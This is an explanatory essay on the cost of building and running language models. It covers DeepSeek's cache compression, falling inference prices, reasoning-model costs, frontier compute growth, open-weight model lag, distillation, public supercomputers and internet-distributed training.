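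### DeepSeek's compressed caches

*DeepSeek-V4* shrinks the KV cache by changing the model itself. Each layer keeps ordinary keys and values only for a short window of recent tokens. For older text, it merges the entries of neighbouring tokens into one, using weights that the model computes. Some layers make one entry for every 4 tokens. In these layers, a small scoring component called the indexer compares the current query with every entry, and attention reads only those with the highest scores. Other layers make one entry for every 128 tokens and read them all. A text of a million tokens therefore produces 250,000 entries in the first kind of layer and about 7,800 in the second.

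DeepSeek estimates that, with a context of a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% as much arithmetic per generated token as its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2 (counted in 8-bit equivalent operations), and 10% as much cache, even though it uses more parameters for each token. The savings shrink on short texts, where there is little earlier text to compress.

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash cuts the cache much further, to 890 bytes per token. Of its 40 layers, 38 use long-range attention, but they share only four caches. Three of the caches hold one entry for every two tokens and the fourth holds one for every token, which makes 2.5 entries per token. Each entry takes 356 bytes, of which 288 store 512 numbers at 4 bits each with their scales, and 68 store a key for the indexer, so 2.5 entries take 890 bytes. A million tokens take 0.89 GB, compared with 328 GB for the Llama model.

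The sharing also reduces the compute needed for prefill. The model's upper 20 layers take their long-range cache from the output of the 20th layer, so most prompt tokens skip the upper half. The model uses 8 billion parameters per token to process the prompt and 16 billion to generate output. This suits agents, which process far more tokens than they generate.

The 890 bytes exclude the weights, the Engram tables and the recent-token window. The window covers 128 tokens in every layer, and DeepSeek keeps it at 8 bits because it is sensitive to rounding. Based on the model's settings, the window takes roughly 2.6 MB per conversation, regardless of length. That is negligible at a million tokens, but it is more than the compressed cache takes in conversations shorter than about 3,000 tokens.

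When DeepSeek stored V4's caches for later reuse, these windows took up nearly half the space. It now keeps them in ordinary memory for a few minutes and then discards them. If a user returns later, rebuilding the window exactly would require recomputing the last 5,120 tokens, because each of the 40 layers looks back another 128. The server recomputes only the last 128, which gives an approximation. The model's internal state can therefore depend on where the cached text ended, so this optimisation can change what the model computes.

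DeepSeek calls the loss of quality from 4-bit caching "marginal" and that from the approximate windows "negligible". Its comparisons between whole models are less useful here, because better training could hide a real loss from compression. Before fine-tuning, V4.1-Flash roughly matched V4-Pro on knowledge, reasoning and coding with a third of the parameters, but DeepSeek had trained Flash on 45 trillion tokens instead of 33 trillion and improved the data. DeepSeek also trained the model with most of these changes in place, so that it could adapt to them. This is co-design as Bommasani and colleagues meant it, and an engineer with only the finished weights could not have done most of it.

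### How fast prices have fallen

Methods like these should make a given answer cheaper, and prices have fallen, though estimates of how fast vary widely. An early study by the research organisation Epoch AI found that prices fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. It tracked the price per token, so it didn't account for newer models often writing many more tokens to reach an answer.

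A later Epoch estimate, Roodman (2026), *The plunging price of thought*, tracks the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill since 2023. The cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. Roodman and Bye (2026), summarizing that work in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, add that the cost falls fastest just after a model first reaches a score, at a rate of 75-fold a year, and that the rate slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new capability. Their most striking example is a 75% score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, which cost about 30 cents a question with an o3 model that OpenAI released in January 2025 and 0.04 cents with GPT-5.6 Luna less than 18 months later. That fall of more than 700-fold is far from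 typical, since the average rate would have produced a fall of about 47-fold in that time.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) found in *The Price of Progress* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. They calculated each model's cost by multiplying the tokens it used on a benchmark by the lowest price on offer, for dates between April 2024 and November 2025. Their estimate used only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost. When they included all models, the fall was about half as large.

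They also tried to separate the causes. Anyone may serve an open-weight model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. They took the price trend for these models alone and divided it by the fall in hardware prices. This left a fall of about 3 times a year, which they attribute to algorithms. They count everything except hardware and competition as algorithms, including better training data, mixtures of experts, distillation (training a model on a stronger one's outputs) and the serving methods described above. They couldn't determine how much each contributed.

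*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) reports a much slower decline, using a price index of the kind that statistical agencies use for computers. Between January 2025 and July 2026, list prices per token at equal capability fell by about 40% a year, or a factor of 1.7. The index averages over models of all kinds, including many that a careful buyer would avoid, which must explain part of the gap. But even the cheapest models in Zhu's data fell in price more slowly than the other studies found. Almost all of the decline came from new models, as the prices of existing ones barely changed. Zhu could not establish any decline in the price per completed task, but had too little data on tasks to test Epoch's result.

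All these studies use prices, which can be lower than costs. Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (2026) reported that AI companies were holding prices down to win users and might raise them to show profits before going public. In a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, a reader named Nils Lehr suspected that the curve would be much flatter if it included the companies' losses. Subsidies may well distort the level of prices, but they are a weaker explanation for the trend. A constant subsidy does not make prices fall, and no plausible growth in subsidies would produce a 13-fold drop every year for three years. The open-weight figures are further evidence against this explanation, because companies that only host someone else's model have less reason to sell at a loss.

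The objection that benchmarks differ from real work seems harder to answer. Another commenter pointed out that real tasks also involve retries, checking and human approval, which don't get cheaper as fast as tokens do. Developers may also tune small models specifically for benchmarks. Roodman and Bye accept that benchmarks are an imperfect proxy and ask readers not to treat their numbers as exact.

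### Reasoning models and the bill

The philosopher Toby Ord argues that cheaper tokens may not keep inference affordable, because recent progress depends on using more of them. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers trains reasoning models to write long chains of thought before they reply. Ord's *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025) compares Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 with the earlier model he took to be its base. Sonnet 3.7 scored 34 percentage points higher on a set of hard mathematics problems, but only 6 points higher when he held the length of the reasoning fixed. The other 28 points came from reasoning up to 30 times as long. Developers can spread the cost of training over more users, but they must pay for the longer reasoning each time a model uses it.

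Later that month, Ord argued in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that reinforcement learning itself uses computation inefficiently. He estimated from the slopes of OpenAI's charts that it takes 10,000 times as much of this training to match the gain from 100 times as much inference. If he is right, longer answers are the main remaining way to turn computation into better performance.

In Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Jean-Stanislas Denain agreed that a new capability can be expensive at first, but replied that the expense does not last. Reaching about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, took 43 million tokens with OpenAI's o4-mini in April 2025 and 5 million with GPT-5.2 that December. Although GPT-5.2 cost more per token, the total cost fell about threefold in eight months. Denain estimated that costs generally fall by a factor of very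 roughly 5 to 10 a year, so a job that costs $50,000 today might cost $500 in two years. He thought Ord's 10,000-fold figure rested on too few data points, taken from charts with no numbers on their horizontal axes. He conceded that distilled models seem more brittle, that benchmarks may overstate their abilities, and that there is probably a size below which a model can't be a capable agent.

Denain's argument is more convincing for any fixed capability. Ord's worry is mostly about the newest models, and there his evidence is mixed. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Ord used a chart from the evaluation group METR to estimate what agents cost per hour of the human work they replace. For the longest tasks that o3 could complete half the time, he got $350 an hour, compared with $120 for a human engineer. He warned that the price data for OpenAI's models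 might be several times too high, and called his evidence for rising hourly costs moderate. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* objects that models naturally use more computation on bigger jobs. AI becomes less competitive only if its cost rises as a share of what a person would charge for the same job.

Gundlach and colleagues found in the same data that the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, while the cost of running the best models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year because those models were larger and reasoned at greater length. On GPQA Diamond, scores improved only about half as fast when the researchers held spending fixed. Watkins (2026), in *AI keeps getting cheaper. Your bill keeps going up*, compares the result to model-year pricing, in which last year's capabilities get cheaper while the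 latest stay expensive. A company that always moves to the newest model may never see its bill fall. A company that stays with an older model can also pay more if low prices encourage heavier use. For example, its bill triples if the price of a task falls to a tenth and it runs the task thirty times as often.

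## Compute growth and who can build foundation models

Bommasani and colleagues wrote in 2021 that co-design would help "democratize" advances in model quality. In the introduction to the same report, they expected the barrier to building foundation models to keep rising until even startups struggled to compete with the largest technology companies. Both can happen at once because cheaper computation also helps the leading companies.

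### What a frontier run costs

The 2021 chart shows the arithmetic needed to train the leading language models growing about tenfold a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the growth at fivefold a year since 2020. Over five years, these rates would multiply the arithmetic by 100,000 and about 3,100, respectively. The largest known training run, according to Epoch AI, is xAI's Grok 4, at roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Larger runs may exist, since most leading companies no longer disclose these figures. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, about five years after GPT-3. At the 2021 growth rate, a leading model released at that time would have needed about 60 times as much arithmetic as Grok 4.

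The cost of a frontier run has risen more slowly than its compute, by 3.5 times a year, because each operation keeps getting cheaper. Dividing the fivefold annual growth in compute by 3.5 gives 1.43, close to Epoch's separate estimate that chip performance per dollar has improved 1.49-fold a year since 2023. On a logarithmic scale, cheaper computation accounts for less than a quarter of the growth in training compute, and higher spending accounts for the rest. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* that costs had grown more slowly, by 2.4 times a year since 2016. Even at that rate, a frontier run becomes 80 times as expensive after five years.

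### Efficiency also helps the leaders

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, treat a model's performance $p$ as a function of the money $i$ spent on computing:

$$p = f_a(f_h(i)).$$

The function $f_h$ gives the number of operations a given budget buys, and $f_a$ gives the performance those operations produce. Cheaper chips raise $f_h$, and better algorithms raise $f_a$. Either improvement has an *access effect*, which lowers the cost of a given level of performance, and a *performance effect*, which raises the performance possible on a given budget.

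If training becomes ten times more efficient, a run that used to cost $100 million costs $10 million, and more organisations can afford it. But a company that still spends $100 million gets a run that would previously have cost $1 billion, so it has a better model by the time smaller builders can match its old one.

The leader's advantage shrinks if better performance stops being useful. Software has recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a richer developer gains almost nothing there. But in trading or litigation, a slightly better model might win most of the reward. Pilz and colleagues also note that leading companies keep raising their spending and have become reluctant to publish their algorithmic advances.

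A builder that matches the leader today but keeps its budget fixed will fall between five and six months further behind each year if the leader's budget grows 3.5-fold a year. This assumes that chips improve 1.49-fold a year and algorithms 2.83-fold, a common estimate for the decade to 2023. The builder's own models still improve enormously, because after five years its budget goes about 1,300 times as far as it did at the start. But the leader's budget then buys 525 times as much as the builder's, and the leader passed the builder's new level 2.3 years earlier.

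### Algorithms that pay off at scale

The tenfold example assumes that a better algorithm raises efficiency as much on a small budget as on a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They started from an existing estimate that algorithms had made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, and tried to identify the sources of that gain.

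"On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI" reports experiments that trained small language models with and without particular innovations. Most innovations saved less than half the computation. All of them together, including the switch to the transformer from an older design called the LSTM, made training 7.9 times as efficient, although multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7. Adding published estimates for mixtures of experts, better data and better ways of splitting text into tokens brought the total to about 76, far short of the 22,000-fold gain estimated for 2012 to 2023.

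The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale. It needed 7.9 times less computation to reach one level of accuracy and 29 times less to reach a higher one. Gundlach and colleagues extended this trend to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which they took as typical of notable models in 2023, and accounted for a total efficiency gain of 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from two changes that matter more in larger runs. The larger contribution came from the transformer, and the rest of the 88% came from the 2022 "Chinchilla" finding that developers should increase training data in step with parameters instead of adding mostly parameters, as they had been doing. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain might be only 20-fold, less than hardware gained in a decade.

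Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithmic progress has favoured developers with more computing power. But a training run of 10¹⁶ FLOP is tiny, taking one A100 32 seconds at peak speed. Even 1.3 × 10²² FLOP would take eight A100s about five months at 40% utilisation, which a well-equipped university group could manage. The result therefore explains why a very small project gains little from better algorithms, but it is weaker evidence about a startup competing with OpenAI, since both can train at scales large enough to benefit from the transformer. The conclusion also extrapolates far beyond the experiments, in which the largest transformer had 29 million parameters, and the team did not test changes in data.

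*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that past progress favoured large scale but offers another possible reason. Researchers may have developed algorithms for large runs because their budgets were growing. If so, researchers on tighter budgets might have found improvements that worked better for small models.

### Open-weight models

The best evidence that capabilities spread is how quickly open-weight models catch up with proprietary ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked up each open-weight model's score on a common index and found the date when a publicly available proprietary model first reached that score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

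Other estimates are similar. Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own index, and DeepSeek put V4 three to six months behind the leading models on reasoning. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a longer lag, of six to seven months, in computer security. All these comparisons use released models, but companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

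The lag has not steadily increased. Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when Meta released it in July 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out in November 2026. By the calculation above, a builder on a fixed budget would have fallen about a year further behind over that period. The developers of open-weight models must therefore have increased their budgets or found some other way to keep up.

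They also have substantial resources. Amazon is one of the world's largest owners of AI chips. Reflection, the startup that trained the 501-billion-parameter Beam model, used about 3.2 million chip-hours for the main run. If renting a chip cost $5 an hour, which is only a guess, the run cost about $16 million. By the usual measure, it did more than ten times as much arithmetic as GPT-3's training run, so access to training at that scale has widened. But Reflection had raised $2 billion in 2025, and a new developer also has to pay for staff, data and failed experiments.

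Downloading a model is much easier than building one. Anyone may run DeepSeek-V4-Pro or adapt it with a small set of extra weights, but its 1.6 trillion parameters would fill the memory of ten 80 GB chips even at 4 bits per parameter. Training a comparable model from scratch also requires the data and the recipe. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, therefore distinguishes open weights, which people can download and run, from open source, which includes the training data and code. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source requires.

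Bommasani and colleagues warned that researchers might not be able to find a better architecture or training objective just by studying an existing model. With only a finished model, researchers can test changes to its weights but not changes that must be made at the start of training.

### Distillation

Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs, is a cheaper way to catch up. The new model can learn to solve problems with far less computation than it would need by trial and error.

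DeepSeek compared distillation with reinforcement learning in its 2025 paper on R1, a reasoning model. It trained one copy of a 32-billion-parameter Alibaba model by reinforcement learning and another on examples generated with R1. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the first copy scored 47% and the second about 73%. However, both copies started from a model that Alibaba had already trained at great expense. Distillation also needs a stronger model to learn from, so by itself it is better suited to catching up with the best models than to surpassing them.

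Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that three US security agencies had accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. The practice is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid using their models' outputs to build competitors. In November, Reuters reported that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique. An unnamed American official told Reuters that the US government considered it the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

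The public evidence does not settle how large a factor such copying is. DeepSeek's compressed caches and lookup tables are engineering advances that no one could have copied from a chatbot's answers. But they mostly make a model cheaper to train and run, and the model could still have gained some of its abilities from a competitor's outputs. If the American official is right, the short lag is weaker evidence of an independent ability to build models, and the lag could grow if American companies managed to block large-scale copying.

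### Money and unpublished methods

EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports from the company's stock-market filing that Anthropic, which Bommasani and colleagues listed among the startups of 2021, now has $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing. Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026. The obligations extend over almost two decades, and Anthropic also needs computing to serve its customers, so the total is not the price of a training run.

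Actual spending better shows the current barrier. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Startups can still reach the frontier, but only if investors and cloud companies will finance them on this scale.

Ownership of the chips has become more concentrated too. Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. They rent much of it out, so these figures don't measure who trains models. Epoch AI thinks most AI computing probably does not go to the leading developers yet, but that their share may grow much larger within a few years.

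The leading companies keep their methods secret, which is a barrier in addition to money. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models, which measures how badly each predicts unseen text, here OpenAI's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Anthropic then released its own loss curve with an article, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, in which Kaplan (2026) noted that companies rarely share such data.

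The curves do not show how the companies achieved the gains. gw (2026) argued in *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of ordinary research progress all at once. That would make the acceleration partly a one-off, which would not help outsiders much because they would still have to discover the same improvements. Open-weight developers have kept up so far, but this acceleration is less than a year old.

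### Public computers

Bommasani and colleagues proposed public computing as one of two remedies for unequal access. Universities have far less computing power than companies. For *$100K or 100 Days* (2024), Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed 50 researchers at 35 institutions. Most could use between one and eight GPUs for days or weeks at a time, and 85% had no budget for renting more in the cloud. The sample was small and is now two years old. The same team also used more efficient settings to reproduce the training of a billion-parameter model on 4 GPUs in 18 days. The original training took 64 GPUs three days, so the total fell from 192 GPU-days to 72.

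The US National Science Foundation started a pilot of the National AI Research Resource in January 2024. Researchers and teachers apply for time on government supercomputers, or for cloud credits, models and data that companies have donated. By mid-2025 the pilot had helped more than 400 research teams. These resources are useful for studying and adapting models, but no single team gets enough to train a frontier model. A government task force had proposed spending $2.6 billion on the full resource over six years, which is less than Anthropic now spends on computing and infrastructure in a month.

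European governments have built larger machines. Britain's Isambard-AI has 5,448 NVIDIA GH200 chips, and Germany's JUPITER has about 24,000. Each GH200 contains one GPU of the H100 generation. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s. JUPITER has less than 2% of that, and many research groups share it.

Public supercomputers can train large models when one project gets a large share of their capacity. In Switzerland, a public consortium used them to train Apertus and released the model's weights, data and training code, as Mozilla describes. Apertus has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which implies about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 20 times GPT-3's total and about an eightieth of Grok 4's. Public computing can therefore support research on how to build large models, which open weights alone cannot, but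 only at a scale well below the frontier.

### Training over the internet

The other remedy was to combine volunteers' computers over the internet. Ordinary data parallelism is impractical there because the copies of the model exchange gradients at every step. For a model with 10 billion parameters, the gradients take up 20 GB at two bytes each. Sending them once over a 1 gigabit-per-second connection takes 160 seconds, whereas a training step might take only a few seconds.

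DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023, has the copies communicate much less often. Every site starts with the same weights $\theta$ and trains alone on its own data for, say, 500 steps, ending with weights $\theta_i$. It then sends the difference $\theta - \theta_i$. The system averages the differences from all $k$ sites,

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(\theta - \theta_i),$$

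and treats $\Delta$ as if it were a gradient. A second optimiser, which also takes account of the direction of previous updates, uses it to adjust the shared weights, and every site starts again from the result. The 160 seconds of sending now come once in 500 steps, or 0.32 seconds per step.

Training at several sites that exchange updates infrequently changes what the training computes, because the sites' copies of the model drift apart between exchanges. In DeepMind's tests, training across eight sites performed as well as ordinary training while communicating 500 times less, but the models had at most 400 million parameters.

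The largest completed training run over the internet appears to be that of Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. The company Covenant AI described it in March 2026. Participants could join or leave during training, and they sent only a small part of each update, encoded in very few bits.

| Model | Who trained it | Training FLOP | Share of Grok 4's total |
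|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | OpenAI | 3.1 × 10²³ | 1/1,600 |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | Participants over the internet | 4.8 × 10²³ | 1/1,050 |
| Apertus (2025) | Swiss public consortium | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 1/80 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | DeepSeek | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 1/50 |
| Grok 4 (2025) | xAI | 5 × 10²⁶ | 1 |

The figures for Covenant-72B, Apertus and DeepSeek-V4-Pro are estimated as $6ND$. They leave out reinforcement learning, which made up a large part of Grok 4's total, so the table somewhat overstates the gap between Grok 4 and the others. Six years after OpenAI trained GPT-3, a network of participants has trained a model with more computation.

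Few of those participants could have used a home computer. DiLoCo reduces communication but not memory, and each site normally holds a complete copy of the model. At the usual 16 bytes per parameter, training a 72-billion-parameter model takes 1.15 TB, or fifteen 80 GB chips at every site, before counting activations. Splitting one copy among several homes would reduce the memory each one needs, but their computers would have to exchange activations at every step over the same slow connections.
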